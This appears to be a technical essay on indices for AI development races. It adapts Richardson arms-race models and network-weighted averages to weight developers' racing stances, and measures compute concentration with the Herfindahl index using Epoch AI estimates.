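Each country arms in response to the other's arms ($k$ and $l$), slows its arming because of the burden of the arms it already has ($a$ and $b$), and has a constant grievance or goodwill towards the other ($g$ and $h$).

To apply this to two AI developers, let $x$ and $y$ be how far each one's racing effort stands above a calm baseline. Take the invented values

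$$\dot x = -0.2x + 0.9y, \qquad \dot y = 0.1x - 0.2y,$$

with time in years and no grievances. Developer X reacts strongly to Y, while Y hardly reacts to X.

The obvious index is the sum, $x + y$, but its current value isn't enough to predict whether it will rise or fall. The sum is 10 at both $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, yet it initially falls at a rate of 1 a year from the first point and rises at a rate of 7 a year from the second. After ten years it has reached about 18 from the first and 54 from the second.

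So try an index $x + cy$ and look for a value of $c$ that does better. Its rate of change is

$$(0.1c - 0.2)\,x + (0.9 - 0.2c)\,y.$$

For this to depend only on the index, the coefficient of $y$ has to be $c$ times the coefficient of $x$:

$$0.9 - 0.2c = c\,(0.1c - 0.2), \quad\text{so}\quad c^2 = 9.$$

With $c = 3$, the rate of change is $0.1x + 0.3y$, which is 10% of $x + 3y$. If two races have equal values of $x + 3y$ today, they will have equal values at every later time, however the effort is split. The other solution, $c = -3$, gives $x - 3y$, which shrinks by 50% a year and soon becomes negligible.

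If $A$ is the matrix of coefficients and $w^{\mathsf T}$ is the row vector of weights, the condition is $w^{\mathsf T}A = \lambda w^{\mathsf T}$, so $w$ is a left eigenvector of $A$. The eigenvector with the largest growth rate $\lambda$ is the one to use for the long run. Its weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.25 for X and 0.75 for Y.

These weights measure influence, not size. In the long run X's effort settles at three times Y's, but a unit of Y's effort counts three times as much as a unit of X's because X responds to it so strongly. Weighting by size would be worse than no weighting. It would give the index $3x + y$, which falls at 17% a year when all the effort is X's and rises at 250% a year when it is all Y's.

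Equal weights work when $l - a = k - b$, because the plain sum then follows its own equation. Richardson relied on a special case of this. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, he added up the defence budgets of two opposing alliances before the First World War, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary, and assumed that $k = l$ and $a = b$ because the alliances were of similar size. The total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Its yearly growth, plotted against its level, lay almost on a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 a year.

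That isn't strong support for the plain sum, because counting either alliance twice gives a line that still explains over 99% of the variation. The two sides' budgets rose by nearly the same proportion over the period, so changing their weights makes little difference to the fit. We also can't tell who influences whom from data in which rivals move together.

### What changes the weights

Richardson also considered countries that react to the gap between them instead of to the rival's level. The example then becomes

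$$\dot x = 0.9(y - x) - 0.2x, \qquad \dot y = 0.1(x - y) - 0.2y.$$

The right index is now $x + 9y$, and it shrinks by 20% a year. In this model, a pair that responds only to gaps never escalates without limit, whatever the coefficients. Richardson concluded that this kind of rivalry can't be the only factor, since arms races do happen. Among AI developers, one company may speed up because its rival is going fast, and another only because it is behind. The two look alike when they are behind, but they imply different weights and, in this example, even a different direction for $R$.

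Leaving out a developer, even one that looks minor, can also reverse the forecast. Smith notes that three countries can form an unstable group even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each developer's effort fades at a rate of 1 and responds to each rival's effort at a rate of 0.6. Total effort then shrinks by 40% a year with two developers but grows by 20% a year with three.

Stability also depends on how long each side takes to react. Without delays, Richardson's pair is stable if $ab > kl$, meaning that restraint outweighs mutual fear. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let every response lag by the same time and find that a long enough lag destabilises even a pair that meets this condition. With $a = b = 0.4$ and $k = l = 0.2$, the pair stays stable only if the lag is below about 2.6 years,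 a third of the limit in earlier work by Hill, which they correct.

In this symmetric case the plain sum is the correct index, and it would stay stable with lags of up to 7.9 years. The difference between the two sides becomes unstable at a lag of 2.6 years, swinging ever more widely as each overreacts to outdated information. With a three-year lag, $R$ would settle towards its equilibrium while the two developers took turns racing harder. Frontier developers surely react sooner than that, but they also change faster, and stability depends on the lag multiplied by the speed of response.

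Estimating the coefficients from data is hard. Smith reports that most surveys find little time-series evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were one of the better-fitting cases, until the relationship seemed to break down after 1997. The coefficient $a$ can stand for exhaustion, the speed at which a country adjusts to a target, or bureaucratic inertia. Exponential growth, which Richardson took as support for his equations, can have causes inside each country and involve no reaction to a rival. Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". AI developers have far shorter histories than countries do, so any influence weights for them will be rough guesses. It is safer to calculate $R$ with several sets of weights and see whether the conclusion changes.

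A more basic objection is that AI development isn't a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that it has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. The first point doesn't undermine a race index, because neither a stance nor Richardson's equations need a finish line. The second is an argument for influence weights, because a developer that everyone else copies affects the whole field in a way that its compute share doesn't measure. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

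### Imitation and network-weighted averages

Richardson's countries provoke one another. Developers may also simply copy what the others do, and a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot covers that case. In the version that Golub (2025) gives in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, including their own:

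$$x(t+1) = M\,x(t),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$ and each row of $M$ adds up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and the network has no rigid cycle that keeps opinions rotating, all opinions converge on one value. That value is $c^{\mathsf T}x(0)$, a weighted average of the initial opinions, and $c$ is again a left eigenvector, this time with eigenvalue 1. Golub calls the entries of $c$ measures of social influence. One needs few connections to be influential, since a single link from a central person can be enough.

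Suppose the five developers from the example adjust their stances in this way. Each quarter, every developer moves part of the way from its own stance to the plain average of all five. D, the cautious one, is stubborn and moves 10% of the way, while the others move 40%. Since all five get equal attention, influence is inversely proportional to how readily a developer moves. D therefore has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each, which gives

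$$R = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.125 \times (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.50.$$

The plain average starts at 0.62 and drifts down to 0.50, while the influence-weighted index is 0.50 from the first quarter on. If A is the stubborn one instead, everyone ends at 0.725. The compute shares and initial stances are the same in both cases, so a forecaster could not have predicted from either 0.62 or 0.689 which way the group would go. The model is limited because no developer can become more extreme than the most extreme member of the group. Modelling developers who goad each other on requires Richardson's equations or something like them.

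A third set of weights comes from network science. Gao, Barzel and Barabási published the method in *Nature* in 2016, and Kundu, Kori and Masuda (2021) restate and test it in *Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks*. It starts from a network in which each unit $i$ follows

$$\dot x_i = F(x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\,G(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $F$ is what the unit would do alone, $G$ is the effect of one unit on another, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of $j$'s effect on $i$. Adding up the strength of everything a unit does to others gives its out-strength, $s_j^{\text{out}} = \sum_i A_{ij}$. The summary is the average state weighted by out-strength, and it approximately follows a single equation:

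$$x_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_j s_j^{\text{out}} x_j}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{out}}}, \qquad \dot x_{\text{eff}} \approx F(x_{\text{eff}}) + \beta\,G(x_{\text{eff}}, x_{\text{eff}}).$$

The control parameter $\beta$ measures how densely connected the network is. In effect, one representative unit that interacts with itself replaces the whole network.

Out-strength counts only direct influence, whereas the eigenvector also counts influence that passes through other developers. *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks* (Laurence, Doyon and colleagues, 2018) shows that a weighted average follows an equation of this form, to a good approximation, only if its weights are a left eigenvector of the interaction matrix. For random networks, out-strength weights approximate this eigenvector.

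Two or five AI developers aren't a random network, so their out-strengths can be the wrong weights for a race index. In the original Richardson example, the out-strengths are 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y, which gives the index $x + 9y$ instead of the correct $x + 3y$. When that index is at 10, it rises at a rate of 7 if all the effort is X's and falls at a rate of 1 if all the effort is Y's. The plain sum has the same errors with X and Y swapped.

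As Kundu and his co-authors point out, the method also doesn't work when units respond to the difference between them. This rules out DeGroot-style imitation and Richardson's gap model. *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond* (2016) notes that Gao and his colleagues limited their study to networks without negative links. Links between developers might well be negative, for example if one company's slowdown tempts a rival to speed up. Negative links can also produce negative eigenvector weights, and then $R$ is no longer an average. For networks whose members differ widely in their connections, *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) points to several alternatives, including the eigenvector approach.

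Instead of averaging everyone's stance, one could track a single well-chosen member of the group. In *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes* (2024), one such "sentinel" tracked the plain mean of a network with an error more than 75% smaller than that of the out-strength average. This comparison somewhat favours the sentinel, because the out-strength average isn't designed to match the plain mean. In the five-developer example, E's stance of 0.6 is closest to the mean of 0.62, but E would work as a sentinel only if its stance stayed close to the mean as the race changed.

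### When an average misleads

All these averages work best when the group's members are similar. Kundu and colleagues tested the out-strength average on five kinds of system, using networks of 500 units. In four, the error grew with the spread of the units' states, and in the fifth, with the spread of a quantity calculated from those states. The method also misplaced the tipping point in two systems. In one of these, a model of species that benefit each other, the spread stayed below 18% of the mean, compared with 34% in the five-developer example.

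The average stance $R$ can hide danger when stances are polarised and risk rises faster than stance. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger from a developer grows with the cube of its stance. Two developers at 0.5 create a total danger of 0.25, while a pair at 1 and 0, with the same average, creates a danger of 1. Reporting the standard deviation beside $R$ (0.21 in the running example) would at least reveal the difference. If the developers fall into two blocs, such as American and Chinese companies that mainly watch others in their own bloc, a separate average for each bloc is better than a single average for all developers.

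An average is also the wrong index when a single reckless developer can cause a disaster for everyone, as in Gan's model. If the fastest developer largely determines that risk, the natural index is the maximum stance, which is 0.9 in the example. The maximum doesn't fall if the other four developers slow down, which is appropriate because, under this assumption, their slowing down would do little to reduce the risk.

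A tiny developer with a stance of 1 raises the maximum as much as a giant would, so the index should only include developers above some minimum size. The maximum also tends to overstate the highest true stance when scores are noisy, because the highest score is likely to have a positive error. If five developers all have a true stance of 0.6 and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will average about 0.72.

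A threshold count is less sensitive to a single error. It counts the developers whose stance exceeds some level, or adds up their compute. In the example, A and C are above 0.7 and together have 55% of the compute. The count suits questions such as how many companies would have to change course before an agreement became possible. Its drawback is that the threshold is arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.55 adds E, and a developer that moves from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the count although its behaviour has barely changed.

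Between the average and the maximum lies a family of compromises, the power means:

$$R_p = \Big(\sum_i w_i s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. With equal weights and $p = 4$, the example gives 0.71. The choice of $p$ should depend on how steeply one thinks risk rises with stance. Nobody knows this, so it is sensible to report at least the average and the maximum.

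### Scoring three developers in 2026

The scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depend heavily on the evidence used. These scores and the scale behind them are illustrative judgements based on what the Future of Life Institute reports. A developer scores 0 if it has stopped frontier development and 0.25 if it is slowing down whatever its rivals do. It scores 0.5 if it runs at full pace but has promised to stop at a stated danger point regardless of rivals, 0.75 if it would stop only if its rivals also stopped, and 1 if it accepts no condition for stopping.

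Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each pledged at some point to pause on its own if it approached a red line, and all three have weakened or dropped the pledge. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the commitment with a promise to consider a pause depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

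In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed, within days of each other, the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The condition was that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger or end a pause.

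| Developer | Under the earlier pledge | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.4–0.6 | 0.65–0.85 |
| OpenAI | 0.4–0.6 | 0.65–0.90 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.4–0.6 | 0.70–0.90 |
| $R$, equal weights | 0.4–0.6 | 0.67–0.88 |

On these scores $R$ rises from about 0.5 to about 0.78, and the two ranges don't overlap. The weights hardly matter because the three companies have such similar stances. Giving any one of them half the weight and the others a quarter each moves the midpoint only between 0.77 and 0.78. The uncertainty in the scores is many times larger, so a forecaster would do better to spend time on the evidence than on the weights. The weights do matter for the five invented developers, whose stances differ widely.

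But the table scores written commitments. A scorer who used only statements, and took the endorsements of a pause at face value, might give all three companies 0.3 to 0.5 and conclude that the race had eased. A scorer who used conduct might conclude that little had changed, since all three were building more capable systems before and after they rewrote their policies. Some of the institute's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself. So the same events can lower $R$, leave it unchanged or raise it by more than a quarter of the scale, depending on which evidence is scored.

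The race index based on developers' conduct is probably the best guide to the pace over the next few months. The index based on their commitments is more relevant to whether any developer would stop at a red line, though a pledge is weaker than its wording suggests if the developer can rewrite it. Endorsements should get the least weight until someone specifies what would trigger the endorsed action.

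The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so these scores describe the middle of the year, and any later pause would need to be scored as conduct. The effect of a pause on $R$ depends on its length. Suppose one of the three developers halted all frontier work for two weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and otherwise had a stance of 0.78. Its average for the quarter would be 0.66, and $R$ with equal weights would fall by 0.04, well within the scoring error. A halt to only some kinds of training would lower $R$ even less. A pause by one developer would register in a quarterly index only if it lasted most of the quarter or led the others to slow down as well.

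## Measuring how centralised compute is

The race index doesn't show how the hardware is divided among the developers. Compute centralisation, $H$, covers that side of the race. It is the sum of the squared compute shares $c_i$, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Many of them write the shares as percentages, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 instead of 1. In the five-developer example,

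$$H = 0.40^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.2658,$$

and the effective number of developers, $1/H$, is 3.76. The five are as concentrated as 3.76 developers of equal size would be. $H$ is also a probability: pick two chips at random, and $H$ is the chance that the same developer holds both.

Squaring gives the largest developers most of the influence on $H$. A has 40% of the compute but accounts for 60% of $H$, while E has 8% and accounts for 2%. When two developers merge, $H$ rises by twice the product of their shares, because $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$. If B and C merged, $H$ would rise by $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.075$, to 0.341, and the effective number would drop to 2.9.

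$H$ depends on both the number of developers and the inequality between them. With $n$ developers, $H = 1/n + n\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shares. In the example, 0.2 of the 0.2658 comes from there being five developers, and the remaining 0.0658 comes from their unequal sizes.

### What other measures respond to

The top-$k$ share is the sum of the $k$ largest shares. It is easy to calculate because it needs no data on how the small developers divide the rest. But it doesn't change when compute moves within the top group. If A took over nearly all of B's compute, the top-five share would still be 100%.

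Entropy, $-\sum_i c_i \ln c_i$, measures how hard it is to guess who holds a randomly chosen chip. Its exponential is another effective number, 4.28 in the example. Small developers affect entropy more than they affect $H$. If E split into eight developers with 1% each, $1/H$ would rise only from 3.76 to 3.84, but the effective number based on entropy would rise from 4.28 to 5.06.

The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, is half the average gap between two developers' shares, divided by the mean share. It is 0 whenever all shares are equal, regardless of the number of developers. It also depends heavily on which developers are counted. Adding five startups with practically no compute to the example raises the Gini coefficient from 0.31 to 0.65, while $H$ stays the same.

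The table compares the example with two other invented industries that have almost the same $H$. One has two joint leaders, with shares of 0.34, 0.34, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.08. The other has one developer with 51% of the compute and 49 others with 1% each.

| Measure | Running example | Two joint leaders | One giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| $1/H$ | 3.76 | 3.74 | 3.77 |
| Largest share | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
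| Top-two share | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Leader's margin over the runner-up | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Effective number from entropy | 4.28 | 4.23 | 13.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Entropy and the Gini coefficient pick out the giant, but they barely distinguish the running example from the industry with no single leader. Only the largest share and the margin clearly distinguish those two cases. Anyone who reports $H$ for an AI race should also report both of these measures.

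### Where H has a theoretical basis

In one setting, economists can derive $H$ instead of just choosing it. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described that setting in the nineteenth century. Several firms sell an identical product, and each decides how much to make while taking its rivals' output as given. Firm $i$ makes $q_i$ units at a marginal cost of $m_i$, and the price $P$ depends on total output $Q$. One more unit earns the firm $P$, but it also lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. At the firm's best output, these effects balance:

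$$P + P'(Q)\,q_i = m_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P - m_i}{P} = \frac{c_i}{\varepsilon},$$

where $c_i = q_i/Q$ is the firm's market share and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Now weight each firm's margin by its share and add them up:

$$\sum_i c_i\,\frac{P - m_i}{P} = \frac{H}{\varepsilon}.$$

Each firm's share is squared because a larger share both raises the firm's margin and gives that margin more weight in the average. If the five developers rented out identical compute to customers whose demand had an elasticity of 2, the average margin would be 13% of the price.

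This derivation doesn't carry over to racing, where developers compete for a prize and there is no demand curve. A lower $H$ is good for customers in Cournot's model, but in Gan's race model adding labs lowers $H$ and increases danger. A modeller therefore needs a new justification for using $H$ in a race model. One could assume that breakthroughs come one at a time and that each developer's chance of making the next one equals its compute share. Then $H$ is the probability that the same developer makes two in a row. This justification doesn't hold if small teams make more than their share of discoveries.

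Merger-guideline thresholds don't transfer either. US competition authorities use them to decide which mergers to examine more closely, in a market they must first define. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the cut-offs of 0.15 for moderate and 0.25 for high concentration to the networks behind 76 servers that give AI agents access to outside tools. Of these servers, 65 are on Cloudflare's network, which makes $H$ 0.736, or 2.94 times the upper cut-off. The servers are certainly concentrated, but the multiple has no particular meaning, and Cloudflare's squared share accounts for 99% of $H$.

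The thresholds have also changed since the 2010 guidelines set them at 0.15 and 0.25. The 2023 guidelines lowered the upper one to 0.18. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which studies the market for running language models, reports an index of 0.209 for early 2026 and calls the market moderately concentrated, but it is highly concentrated by the 2023 threshold.

### Power among states and voters

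Political scientists had a similar measurement problem with the great powers. James Lee Ray and J. David Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), worked with an index that rescales $H$ to run from 0, when all states are equal, to 1, when one state has everything:

$$\text{CON} = \sqrt{\frac{H - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}.$$

The running example and the industry with two joint leaders both score 0.29. The rescaling removes the effect of the number of states, which makes sense for studying whether power is balanced within a fixed group. But the number of developers is important in an AI race. Two equal developers and ten equal developers both score 0, although most race models treat these as very different races. Like the Gini coefficient, the index is also sensitive to which developers are listed. Adding five negligible startups raises the example's score from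 0.29 to 0.43.

Voting-power indices measure control better. Suppose the five developers voted on a pause, with votes in proportion to compute, and a proposal needed more than half the votes. The index that the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s counts, for each developer, the coalitions that win with that developer and lose without it. There are 12 such coalitions for A, 4 each for B, C and D, and none for E. A therefore has half of the voting power and E has none. B has the same power as D despite having twice the compute.

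With two joint leaders, each leader has 29% of the voting power and each of the three small developers has 14%. The developer with 51% of the compute has all the voting power. So the largest developer's voting power is 50%, 29% and 100% in the three industries, although $H$ is the same in each.

AI developers don't vote with their chips, and a different majority rule would give different numbers. The index makes sense where a real threshold exists, as it could in a treaty that takes effect once holders of a certain fraction of compute have signed it. Without such a threshold, the largest share gives much of the same information and requires fewer assumptions.

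### Owners, users and countries

The choice of unit can change $H$ more than any choice of formula. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts the index at about 0.049 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025. The index is about 0.115 for providers' shares of use on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many companies' models, and 0.141 for cloud providers. Grouping the producers of frontier models by nationality gives 0.554 in 2026, up from 0.298 in 2023. None of these figures measures AI compute directly, but the jump from 0.049 to 0.554 shows how much grouping can matter. Grouping can never lower $H$, because merging two units adds twice the product of their shares.

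The best public data on compute itself come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers") owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter gives lower figures, about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the rise is better established than the size of the share.

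Ownership here means control of the hardware. Epoch AI counts a data centre with outside co-investors as the technology company's own, and rented compute as the cloud provider's. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they are almost absent from the list of owners. Ownership overstates the compute Google and Meta use to develop AI, because they use much of their enormous fleets for advertising, recommendations or, in Google's case, cloud customers.

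The user of compute decides what to train this month. The owner can decline to renew the user's contract or favour its own lab when chips are scarce, but long contracts limit how quickly it can do so. Measuring compute by use is therefore better for identifying who can train the next frontier model, while measuring it by ownership is better for identifying who could cut a developer off. For an international agreement, the natural unit is the state, or the alliance if its members would act together.

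### H from Epoch AI's estimates

A top-five share of 71% is consistent with a wide range of values of $H$. $H$ is smallest if the five have equal shares and every other owner's share is tiny, which gives $5 \times 0.142^2 = 0.101$. If one of the five had almost all of the 71%, $H$ would be close to $0.71^2 = 0.504$. So the effective number of owners, $1/H$, could be anywhere from about two to ten.

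More detailed estimates narrow this down a lot. They measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), converting every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by peak calculation speed. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e. Google held around 5 million, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta at 2.3 million, or 11.5%. That leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Outside the five, Epoch AI estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave held about 0.85 million and Elon Musk's xAI about 0.55 million.

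If the 34.5% is split evenly, and all the remaining owners are too small to matter, $H$ is 0.118. It reaches 0.145 if Microsoft has as much as Google, and Oracle has no more than CoreWeave. A split of about 17% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon and 5.5% for Oracle roughly fits Epoch's estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips, together with Amazon's own Trainium chips. It gives

$$H \approx 0.25^2 + 0.17^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.115^2 + 0.055^2 + 0.043^2 + 0.028^2 \approx 0.125,$$

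or eight effective owners. Google's in-house TPU chips are the largest single item, at almost 4 million H100e with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Moving them to either end of that range, with the other companies' fleets fixed, changes $H$ to about 0.115 or 0.13.

The estimates for users come with complete error ranges. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five frontier labs at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference (running finished models):

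| Lab | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% |

These medians give $H = 0.222$ and an effective number of 4.5. The minimum for five labs is 0.2, when all have equal shares, so these labs are close to equal. If each lab can be anywhere in its range, $H$ can be as low as 0.206 or as high as 0.281. The highest value occurs with Google DeepMind at the top of its range and all the others at the bottom. Both extremes are unlikely. If the five errors are independent, a rough 90% range for $H$ is 0.21 to 0.26.

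The ranking is less certain than $H$. OpenAI has the highest median, but its range overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that the labs are close to equal without knowing which one is ahead.

$H$ depends only on the ratios between fleets, so errors that scale every fleet equally cancel out. If Nvidia had sold 10% fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, most owners' fleets would shrink together and their shares would change little. Errors in converting between chip types don't cancel, because owners use different chips. Google relies mainly on TPUs and OpenAI on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI warns that a chip's usefulness also depends on memory, bandwidth and software, which the H100e doesn't measure.

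Accounting choices also affect $H$. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimates include the compute that cloud companies use to offer Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it, but exclude the compute that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, and $H$ from 0.222 to 0.233.

A rental contract between rivals can change $H$ by use without changing $H$ by ownership. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. If we applied that deal to the end-2025 figures, $H$ by use would rise to 0.236.

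### All compute, frontier compute and new supply

The table shows each lab's share of the five labs' combined compute. Epoch estimates that the five use less than half of all AI compute. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller language models, image generation and other workloads. Chips also take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five labs used 38% of them. If we use shares of all running compute instead, the five labs contribute only 0.033 to $H$.

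| Unit and total | $H$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier labs by use, out of their combined compute | 0.222 | 4.5 |
| The same labs by use, out of all running compute | at least 0.033 | at most 31 |
| Owners, out of all compute sold | about 0.125 | 8 |
| Countries, by the owner's home country | at least 0.61 | at most 1.6 |
| China against everyone else, by ownership | 0.905 | 1.1 |

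The country figure counts CoreWeave and xAI along with the five hyperscalers, which gives American companies at least 78% of the total. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e of smuggled Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 and 2025. At the upper end, China's share would be about 13% and the last figure in the table would fall to 0.77. Smuggling on that scale would barely affect $H$ by company if the chips went to many different buyers, but it matters a great deal in negotiations between governments.

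Even a lab's total compute can be a misleading measure in a race to build more capable systems, because some of it goes to serving customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half went to inference. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If that share was 60%, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI overall but 82% as much for research and training.

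Current shares of the stock are also a poor guide to future shares, because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70% of the stock at the end of a year was added during that year. A developer that starts the year with 10% of the stock and gets 30% of the new chips will end it with 24%.

New supply can therefore give early warning of a change in concentration. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to a group of big cloud companies that excluded Meta. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the group included Meta but still accounted for only slightly over half, and other customers led the growth. The hyperscalers' share of the existing stock was still at its peak. If sales continue this way, and the hyperscalers' own chips don't make up the difference, ownership will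 become less concentrated.

Use of compute may instead become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute, both keep growing fourfold a year, and they reach about 80% within five years. If the two companies have equal shares, their contribution to $H$ rises sixteenfold, from 0.02 to 0.32, while their combined share rises fourfold. Epoch doesn't present this as a forecast, and growth at that rate would need spending on chips that the economy may not support.

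The market for running AI models (inference) has meanwhile become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that its concentration index fell from 0.456 in early 2023 to 0.209 three years later, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Chip ownership can therefore become more concentrated even as the inference market becomes less so.

### Counting relationships instead of chips

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, report an $H$ of just 0.054 across 740 companies in AI compute and hardware, about the same as for 18 companies with equal shares. They searched for public documents about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract relationships such as supply deals, investments and partnerships. A company's share is its fraction of those relationships, counted month by month.

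The 0.054 doesn't contradict the 0.125 for ownership, because it counts a contract for a million chips and a small pilot project as one relationship each. Cen and colleagues point out that weighting companies by something like revenue would probably show more concentration. The count also leaves out secret deals. It is useful instead for finding companies that many others depend on. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, for example, ranks furthest upstream among suppliers, although it wouldn't appear in a list of compute owners.

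In the same data, the choice of measure changes which network looks more centralised. The investment network has a higher Gini coefficient than the network for AI data (0.780 against 0.764), so it looks more unequal, but its $H$ is less than half as large (0.012 against 0.026), which makes it look less concentrated. The measures disagree mainly because the investment network has 2,020 companies and the data network has 559, and a long tail of minor companies raises the Gini coefficient.

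A similar issue affects the study's conclusion that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the share of relationships held by the top 10% of companies both rose between late 2023 and mid-2026. But Cen and colleagues report that $1/H$, the effective number of companies, also trended upwards, which means that $H$ fell. The top 10%'s share and $1/H$ can both rise when many small companies join a network, because the top 10% then includes more companies.

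### Why compute share is not capability share

Compute is an input to AI capabilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes how cheaper chips and better algorithms affect those capabilities. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs have two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, so capabilities spread. The performance effect lets every developer, including the largest, get more out of the same budget, so the biggest spender still reaches each new capability first.

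A small calculation shows what this means for the five developers. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image classification, and that all five keep their budgets constant and have access to the same algorithms. Developer $i$ then catches up with A's present level after

$$9 \log_2\!\left(\frac{c_A}{c_i}\right) \text{ months},$$

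which is 6 months for B, 13 for C, 16 for D and 21 for E. By then A has moved on, so the lags persist. $H$ stays at 0.2658 throughout, even though all five eventually acquire any capability that A has today, including dangerous ones.

Gan's model uses a lead measured in months, and the formula converts compute shares into that lead. $H$ is a poor substitute because it is almost the same in the industry with two joint leaders as in the running example, even though the runner-up's lag is zero in the former and six months in the latter.

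The calculation assumes that developers only use models they trained themselves. That assumption fails when companies publish their models' weights, since anyone with enough chips can then run them. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms that one company keeps secret, which could put a smaller developer ahead. Large developers have historically increased their spending, which would lengthen the lags.

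A group's share of compute can greatly understate its competitive influence, as it does for Chinese developers. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch's count, yet *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter is only one platform, and popularity there doesn't show that a model is the most capable. Some of the gap also arises because the 5% excludes chips that other companies use to run Chinese open-weight models and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

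The value of a compute advantage depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer helps and smaller developers catch up. In zero-sum contests such as algorithmic trading, a slightly better system can take most of the gains. A leader with 40% of the compute might therefore have no advantage in digit recognition but make almost all the profits in trading.

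## Deciding whether two numbers are enough

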